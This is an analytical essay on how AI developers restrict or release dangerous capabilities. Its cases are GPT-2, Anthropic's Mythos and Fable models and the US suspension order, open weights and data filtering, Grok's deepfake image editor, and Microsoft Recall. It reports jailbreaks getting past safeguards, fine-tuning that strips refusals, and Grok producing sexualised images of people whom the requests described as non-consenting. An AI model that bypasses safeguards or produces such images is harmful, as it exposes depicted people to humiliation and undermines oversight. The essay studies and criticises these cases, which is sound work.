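- How much does the capability improve a bad actor's chances beyond what search engines, textbooks and existing models already offer? Developers call this improvement "uplift".
- Does the capability help attackers or defenders more?
- Can the developer take it back after release?
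- How soon will others have the same thing?

The balance between attack and defence differs from field to field. A software company that learns of a flaw can write a fix and send it to customers over the internet, sometimes within days. A vaccine against a new virus takes months at best, and then someone has to make, ship and inject millions of doses. A head start of half a year therefore helps people who defend software a lot, but would help people trying to stop an engineered disease much less. Even in software, attackers have one advantage, because a single unrepaired flaw is enough to let them into a hospital's systems, so the hospital has to repair them all.

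How soon rivals will catch up affects what withholding can achieve. If nobody else is close, a developer may keep a capability from criminals for years. If others will have it in six months, withholding only postpones the harm, and the developer should ask what defenders could do in that time. If they could do a lot, giving the capability to defenders alone may be better than selling it to everyone or withholding it entirely. An unsure developer has some reason to wait, because it can release the capability later but often can't undo a release.

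### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI faced an early version of this decision in February 2019. Its new language model, GPT-2, could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible English. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

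OpenAI and its research partners spent the nine months looking for evidence of the harm they feared from GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the model had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the next largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions it had published.

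By November, withholding the full model no longer achieved much, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy in August. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated now, and some critics suspected at the time that OpenAI wanted publicity. Still, the delay did little harm, since hardly anyone depended on such a model in 2019. OpenAI was also publishing the weights, so it could apply what it learned from a small version only before it published a bigger one. Nine months without visible misuse is reassuring about GPT-2, but it is poor evidence about stronger models. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, because competent propagandists leave few traces.

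### Mythos Preview and its guarded version

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld a model whose dangerous ability was much easier to demonstrate. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the flaw. The model also wrote exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in, usually without human guidance.

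On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give the model to eleven partners and not to the public. The partners included technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected others to have similar models soon, perhaps including people who wouldn't deploy them safely, and wanted defenders to repair their software before then. It said it would offer models of this strength to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

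On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a public release.

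One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which went only to the partners, but with more safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

The two June announcements conflict less than they seem to. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it launched on 9 June were meant to be strong but were imprecise, because the company accepted that they would wrongly refuse many requests so it could release the model sooner. It also began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

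Anthropic published several kinds of evidence that the safeguards were sufficient. In one set of hacking tests, the guarded model made no progress, but the testers didn't try to get around the filters. An outside company sent single harmful requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. A bounty programme provided more useful evidence, because real attackers can be more patient than that. More than 1,000 hours of deliberate attacks in the programme produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period.

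Together, the tests are good evidence that misusing Fable 5 would be slow and expensive. They don't show that a determined team would fail, and Anthropic didn't claim they did. It aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government export-control order that led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

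In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, every one it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

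If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no added capability. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has such narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled a model for each of them would stop nearly all releases. This is a strong objection to the standard the government appeared to apply, but a weaker one to acting quickly. An official who hears that someone has got past the filters on the world's best hacking model can't know within hours whether the finding is trivial, and a suspension can be reversed. The official still owes the company an explanation and a fast way to contest the decision.

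Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear and fair procedures. It believes the June order met neither condition.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

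Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. It also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, opened a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to watch for such reports around the clock. To show that this was enough, it cited its own test of the classifier and the opinion of researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But the government had pulled the model while the old safeguards were in place, so either the order was an overreaction or officials were worried about something other than the strength of the filters.

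Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, based on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If officials had agreed on a scale like this before June, they and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same facts.

Access widened again in August and in October, in two different ways. The table shows the sequence.

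| Date in 2026 | Who had access | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | The same, after meeting security requirements |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with classifiers and 30-day data retention |
| 9 June | Existing partners | Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards |
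| 12 June | Nobody | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended |
| 26 June | A group of US organisations | Mythos 5 restored |
| 1 July | The public | Fable 5 restored, with an extra classifier |
| 21 August | Business customers | Results of Mythos 5 code scans, but no direct use of the model |
| 6 October | Security professionals who apply | Three levels of access, with fewer blocked requests |

### A licensing system without a licensing law

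OpenAI's next release suggested that the June order was not a one-off. On 26 June the company confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the news that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

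An executive order signed at the start of June set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and argues that courts would quickly strike down a permit system with no basis in statute. With Anthropic, the government relied on export law instead. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the June directive required the company to get a licence before exporting the two models to any foreign person. With OpenAI, a request was apparently enough. OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen Anthropic lose two products on 90 minutes' notice.

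Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

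A government check has advantages, because officials don't earn money from a release and may know things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't. But while the criteria are secret, nobody outside can tell whether officials hold two competing companies to the same standard, or whether they delayed a model because it was dangerous or merely because they disliked it. The EU's test for nudification tools is vague too, but anyone can read it and challenge a decision made under it.

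### Does restricted access work?

A common complaint about restricted access, whoever orders it, is that it favours large firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI was also vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its own restricted models. A private company therefore decides which security firms get access, and those firms can offer their customers protection that excluded competitors can't match.

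Anthropic can reply that it chose partners by how many people an attack on them would hurt, which inevitably favours well-known organisations. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and promised $35 million in credits in August. This reply works for widely shared software, but not for a regional hospital whose booking system was written by a contractor who has since retired. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

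Restricted models may also leak, and widening access makes this more likely. If each partner had a 0.5% chance in a year of letting a criminal into its account, the chance of at least one such breach would be about 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The 0.5% is invented, but any small risk per partner adds up as more partners are given access. Competitors can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to do this.

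A stolen login is much less serious than stolen weights, however, because the developer can close the account and read what the thief asked for. Since August, Anthropic has also offered some customers tools that use Mythos 5 but don't accept typed requests. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how these tools run the model in the background and return only a defined result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit.

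This arrangement is clever, but it can't fully separate defence from attack. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, so a dishonest customer could presumably scan somebody else's program and get a list of its flaws. Even a patch shows an expert where the flaw was. The customer would still have to write the exploit without Mythos, which is a real obstacle, but it gets smaller as public models improve.

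The hardest objection to answer is that restriction only delays the spread of a capability. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier argues that "harnesses", the ordinary software that connects a model to tools and directs its next steps, can give cheaper models similar abilities. A company in Prague used a much smaller model and a better harness to reproduce the few Mythos results that outsiders could check. A British group found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful. If Schneier is right, the uplift from Mythos Preview was smaller than Anthropic believed, and some attackers already had an equivalent while most defenders were waiting for permission to use it.

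Anthropic never claimed more than a delay. It expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought that reason enough to keep the model to trusted teams at first. The real issue is how much defenders can repair before the time runs out. Suppose a model of a given strength can find F flaws, defenders fix r of them a week, and attackers get an equally strong model after L weeks. The number of flaws left for attackers is then:

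F − r·L

By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, a scanner then built on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, or about 700 a week. At that rate, defenders would clear 10,000 flaws in about 14 weeks, well before Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up. But if 200 partners each found as many flaws, there would be 40,000, and clearing them would take more than a year. This is only a rough estimate, because the discovery and patching figures come from different programmes and probably cover different kinds of flaw. It also assumes that attackers' models would find the same flaws and that users install the patches.

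The calculation supports Anthropic's view that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations say they expect attackers to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them in the near term. A head start helps defenders only if someone pays for the repairs, so the grants to open-source projects may matter as much as who gets the model.

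### Why open weights change the answer

Anthropic could obey the June order at once because customers used Fable 5 through services that could cut them off. If it had published the weights on 9 June, it would have lost the ability to withdraw the model that day, and the order would have had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded.

Fine-tuning can remove most safeguards, including refusals trained into the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing protections with a few hundred steps or fewer, each step being a small adjustment of the model's parameters. One explanation, which the paper quotes from earlier research by Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can do and leaves the ability underneath, so a little more training brings it back.

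A developer considering publishing a model's weights should therefore judge the model as if it had no safeguards. Publishing can still be justified, because open models let outside researchers study AI closely and keep a few companies from controlling it. It adds little risk if the model gives criminals nothing they can't already download. But the first open model with a new and dangerous ability makes that ability permanently available to anyone, because the developer can't take the weights back.

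Open-weight models also limit how long any restricted release can last. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, and Schneier puts the gap at less than a year. Governments can't easily lengthen that gap. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

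### Removing the knowledge before training

If a safeguard must withstand attempts to remove it, the surest method is never to train the model on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

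The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers and similar texts, and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then checked the rest and rejected those that covered risky biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training set.

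They measured the result with a public multiple-choice test on topics such as virology and bioterrorism. The questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model answered about half of them correctly, compared with a quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did much worse on the test but no worse on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology text related to the threat, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering withstood this, which made it more than ten times as durable as the best protections that developers add after training. But 300 million tokens is only about a two-thousandth of the text the models had originally learned from, and a well-funded group with enough relevant text could train them on more.

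Filtering keeps a model from memorising dangerous facts, but the model could still use those facts when the researchers supplied them in documents, as a web search might. Circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, helped against this. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. A company that runs its own service can at least control what the model's search tool returns, whereas someone with a downloaded copy can give it any document they have.

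Stronger models may also be able to infer more from fewer facts. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are used in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company hadn't trained them for this task, yet its strongest models beat specialised protein models by reasoning from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues worked with small models that they didn't try to make competitive, so their results can't show whether a far more capable model could work out what the filter had removed.

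Filtering doesn't avoid the dual-use problem either. A model trained without virology data is no more useful to a vaccine laboratory than to a terrorist. For a general chatbot with published weights, that is probably a good trade, because few of its users need virology and those who do can apply for access to a hosted model trained on it. The same developer could train both models.

Developers can't make the same trade for software flaws. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning, not to separate knowledge about attacks. Even if a developer deleted every hacking manual from the training data, the model would still find a missing check on the length of a file name, because spotting such mistakes is part of programming well. To remove that ability, the developer would have to make the model worse at writing code, which is what most of its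 customers pay for.

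## Grok's image editing after the restrictions of January 2026

A photo editor that can't undress people is still useful, so a developer loses far less by blocking that ability than by trying to remove hacking skill from a coding model. Elon Musk's company xAI nevertheless let its chatbot Grok alter strangers' photographs on X, Musk's social network, and its safeguards failed on a very large scale. The company then kept the editor and changed the safeguards, and reporters, researchers and regulators have been checking the results since.

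### Three routes to one editor

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes three ways people can reach Grok's image editor.

| Route | Who runs it | Who sees the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which users tag in a thread on X | xAI | Everyone who can read the thread |
| "Grok on X", a chat inside the social network | X Corp. | The user, and anyone the user sends a link |
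| The standalone app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone the user sends a link |

The @Grok account began editing pictures around April 2025. In July xAI introduced a model, Grok Imagine, that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December the company added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The button took the user to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

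A user therefore no longer had to save and upload a stranger's photograph. Tagging @Grok under a woman's holiday picture was even quicker than using the button, and the altered version appeared in the same thread, where her friends might see it.

xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks and noted that people could use such a model for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, because the account only gave people another way to use functions that already existed. The Commissioner disagreed, since a picture that a whole thread can see affects somebody's privacy differently from one in a private chat.

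### 4.4 million images in nine days

X and xAI say they started investigating on 28 December, when they learned that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent. Three days later Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to the Grok account rose sharply.

In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by the @Grok account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

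The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. Because this estimate is scaled up from only 101 images, sampling error means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

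These are counts of images, not victims. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total would include a man who put himself in swimming trunks as a joke, and a classifier can't detect whether the person in a picture agreed to it. But Conger and colleagues found that users had in many cases asked Grok to undress women and children, and that the targets included ordinary users, actresses and musicians. Even if nine in ten of the 1.8 million pictures were jokes among friends, 180,000 would not be.

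### The paywall and the filters

On 8 January (9 January by Futurism's timeline), X began letting only paying subscribers make images through the @Grok account. A payment record makes users easier to trace, and even a small charge puts off people who are only curious. But Futurism pointed out that anyone who paid could still undress people in images.

X went further on 14 January, saying the @Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. It also promised to block such pictures where they are illegal, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

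The changes clearly had an effect on the public account. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, reports that 53% of about 20,000 images from late December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire was below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). A fall in the share is better evidence of a working filter than a fall in the total, because a paywall alone should reduce images of every kind.

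The timing is odd because X didn't announce its ban on bikini edits until the second of those two days. xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner that, on 8 January, it had stopped the @Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. That would explain the fall, but not Futurism's report that subscribers could carry on. Perhaps the first filter caught most requests but not all.

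A week after the January announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The style of swimwear is unlikely to matter much to a woman who never agreed to let a stranger redraw her in it.

Accounts conflict on whether the restrictions covered the two private routes, Grok's app and website. xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended the same measures to both on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover them. AI Forensics found that both could produce far more explicit images than the public account, including full nudity. A male reporter at The Verge got Grok to undress him in photographs on the app, the website and the chat inside X, all for free, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women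 without their consent, still undresses men*.

### The Reuters test

Nine Reuters reporters ran the most informative test. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports the result, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details.

Six men and three women in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that these were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. In some requests they added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse.

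Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests from reporters between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter asked for a picture of a self-conscious colleague in a bikini to share around the office. Grok made it, then made more after the reporter said the man had been abused as a child, and again after the reporter said he had seen the pictures and was crying.

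Reuters asked xAI for comment, waited five days and ran a second round on 27 and 28 January, in which Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If Grok had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The true change could plausibly be anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 30 percentage points, and Reuters could not say whether xAI had changed the model or its policy.

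Grok failed to comply 24 times across the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently artificial person. Some of these may have been malfunctions rather than refusals.

The reporters also put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one.

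A filter usually can't determine whether the person in a photograph agreed to an edit. In this test, the user stated in the request that the person had not agreed, so a system that read the text could have refused. xAI therefore can't attribute these 74 pictures to a lack of information about consent.

For the same reason, the rivals' perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. The test doesn't show what ChatGPT or Gemini would do if a user didn't mention that a colleague objects, and someone who wants to humiliate that colleague has no reason to mention it. The reporters also didn't measure how many harmless edits the rivals refuse. They did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so they could not establish whether it would have made pictures covered by American law on intimate images. The 98 requests came from nine people who were trying to provoke a failure, so they can't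 show how often ordinary use leads to one.

### Evidence from the spring and summer

NBC News reported on similar material in April. X's safety team responded that it prohibited people from "using our tools to undress real people", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The article also describes a June review by WIRED magazine.

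WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a member of the US Congress. Some were animated or obviously artificial, but others looked like photographs. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. The site hides dates and keeps most creations private, so the review can't show how many pictures users made after January, or how many exist. Neither company answered WIRED's questions, though the material disappeared soon afterwards.

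Researchers who spoke to WIRED still thought the filters had reduced the "undressing" of real people. Fewer such pictures were appearing on X, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the restrictions. Those complaints are quite good evidence, because people who want fake nudes have no motive to make xAI's filters look effective. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes for almost a decade, thought Grok had improved but remained below the standard of other mainstream tools.

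ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked WIRED's test requests. Gemini rejected one but carried out another, which put a celebrity in a giant's hand, so the comparison with Grok was less one-sided than the one in January.

X has published little about how well its changes worked. In March it told the Privacy Commissioner that the changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner replied that nobody could interpret this without knowing what X had halved. AI Forensics measured a much steeper fall, but it counted images of people in minimal attire, many of which may not have broken X's rules. xAI gave the Commissioner no figures for the standalone app and website.

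### Who answers for the picture

X and xAI told the Commissioner that they had no process for getting consent from the people depicted, and that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. xAI acted on this view in July, when it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters sent it detailed questions.

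The Commissioner held the companies accountable because they had built the editor, hosted it and offered it for commercial gain. Users can be responsible as well, and suing one of them may deter others. But a company can't sue over each of hundreds of thousands of pictures, and it could have refused to make them.

User reports also led X to remove very few of the images. By 6 March, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, where it has about 8.8 million daily users. The 126 posts don't include any that X found through its own searches, but the number suggests that user reports can do little against a tool that makes millions of images.

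In the findings of June 2026, the Commissioner accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor. With robust safeguards from the start, they could have offered one at comparable cost that was unlikely to make sexualised deepfakes. The Commissioner also criticised them for taking more than ten days to bring in technical measures after starting their crisis procedure on 28 December.

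The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine, which was already on sale, on all their products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. X and xAI said a suspension was not warranted and pointed to newer measures. xAI had improved its detection of requests to alter clothing, stopped non-paying users from making images in the main image section of its app and website, and begun testing a system that takes more account of context. The companies did agree to annual audits by an independent third party.

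The Commissioner welcomed these steps but found that the companies had not "demonstrated the effectiveness" of their safeguards. The dispute was over who should bear the risk until they did. Suspending the image editor would have left subscribers without it for some weeks or months, and they could have used a rival's. Keeping it available meant that people who had never used Grok would suffer if the new filters failed.

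### The investigations in December 2026

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January and has not yet reached a decision. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a flaw that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material. That flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

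The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says the case has entered a new phase in which Ofcom will decide whether X met its duties. According to Ofcom's own page, however, the regulator is still gathering evidence and would have to issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before reaching a final decision. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year. The largest possible fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

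Even a finding against X would leave much of the problem unaddressed. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act covers pictures that users share, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. If such pictures are pornographic, the service has to check users' ages, but this does not protect the person depicted. British law therefore offered the least protection on Grok's app and website, where its safeguards also seem to have been weakest.

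The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It was still open when the EU's separate ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X had to identify the risks of its services each year, but none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

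Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The omission from X's reports is easy to verify. The motive is an inference, but it is consistent with accounts that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

American states have begun to act too. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which has owned both companies since February (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about the safeguards. Oregon also argues that the companies broke trade law simply by making Grok available without adequate safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). To rule on that claim, a court would have to consider what safeguards are adequate,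 which no regulator has yet done for Grok in a final decision.

### Weak safeguards, or the wrong feature?

Poor safeguards explain much of what happened. xAI underestimated the risk and took eleven days to introduce its first technical restrictions. Two weeks after the second set, Grok was still making pictures that users had described as non-consensual. Rival systems refused the same requests, so the necessary filters existed.

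xAI had also given its filters a harder job. Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", so the system has to work out whether the person in a picture is real. A company that blocks nearly all sexual images can skip that judgement. Some of the weakness therefore came from a decision about what to sell.

Another explanation is that xAI protected the public account and neglected the private routes. The January evidence fits this well, since the share of sexualised pictures on the public account fell sharply while the app and website kept producing them. It was reasonable to start with the public account, because a picture in a public thread can humiliate somebody within minutes. But a user can download a picture from the website and post it anywhere. If xAI extended its measures to every route on 14 January, as it says, then Reuters' second round is evidence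 that the filters were weak rather than absent. In either case, the remedy is filters that work on every route.

The rivals' refusals largely settle the question for photo editing in general. A company can offer a useful editor that refuses sexualised edits of real people, at least when the request reveals what the user is doing.

The Reuters test doesn't settle whether guardrails can make it safe to edit strangers' posts, because users had to upload a photograph to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. X supplied the photographs, put an editing button on them and let @Grok publish its version under the original. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier nudifying tools had never been so easy to use or so widely distributed. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

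Even with a perfect filter for sexual content, a stranger could make a woman look drunk in her graduation photograph and post the result where her family would see it. The objection that led people to reject Meta's Muse Image feature would therefore still apply.

The evidence suggests that the feature was not solely to blame. The @Grok account had been editing pictures for months, and the "Edit Image" button was a week old when Musk posted his bikini picture. The number of images then rose fourteenfold, so publicity and imitation also mattered. People also asked the account for other kinds of images. Even by the Center's broader definition, about 1.5 million of the 4.4 million images were not sexualised, roughly five times the account's entire output in the previous nine days. But nobody has published how many of those 1.5 million altered a stranger's photograph, or whether the strangers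 minded. The count also leaves out pictures that people made with the button and kept on Grok's website.

X could have learned in January what people wanted the feature for by blocking edits that undress people and counting how many users left. But X introduced its paywall on the same day that xAI says it introduced the first filter, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two. The companies could do so from their own records, by checking how many people who were already subscribers on 8 January stopped editing other people's pictures.

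X could also have added an opt-in switch and required approval of each picture, changes that would probably have made Muse Image acceptable. Friends could still add silly hats to one another's pictures. A stranger could still save a photograph and upload it to the website, where preventing misuse would depend on filters, but X would no longer be offering every user's pictures for editing.

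## Other products withdrawn and brought back

xAI kept Grok's image editor on sale while it changed the safeguards, and reporters could still get it to sexualise people who hadn't consented. Other companies took a contested product off the market before bringing it back, or removed the function that caused the trouble and sold the rest. Some of their changes worked better, mostly when customers had no use for the behaviour that people complained about.

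### Microsoft Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Security researchers found that an early version stored the text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database on the computer. Malware could therefore copy a long record of someone's messages and bank pages. Microsoft postponed Recall a few days before its planned launch that June.

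Microsoft released Recall in April 2025 with several changes. It now stays off until the user turns it on, encrypts what it saves, and requires a face scan, fingerprint or PIN before showing saved content. A filter is meant to skip screenshots that contain passwords, card numbers or identity numbers.

The technology site Tom's Hardware tested the filter in December 2024, while Recall was still in preview. The filter skipped the payment pages of two online shops but let Recall record a card number typed into Notepad and a Social Security number in a loan application. The Register ran similar tests in August 2025 and found that the filter still missed some card numbers and passwords. Microsoft should be able to fix the missed card numbers, because they have a standard format that software can check. Unlabelled passwords are harder to detect, because software can't easily tell whether a string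 such as "TuesdayOtter7" is a password.

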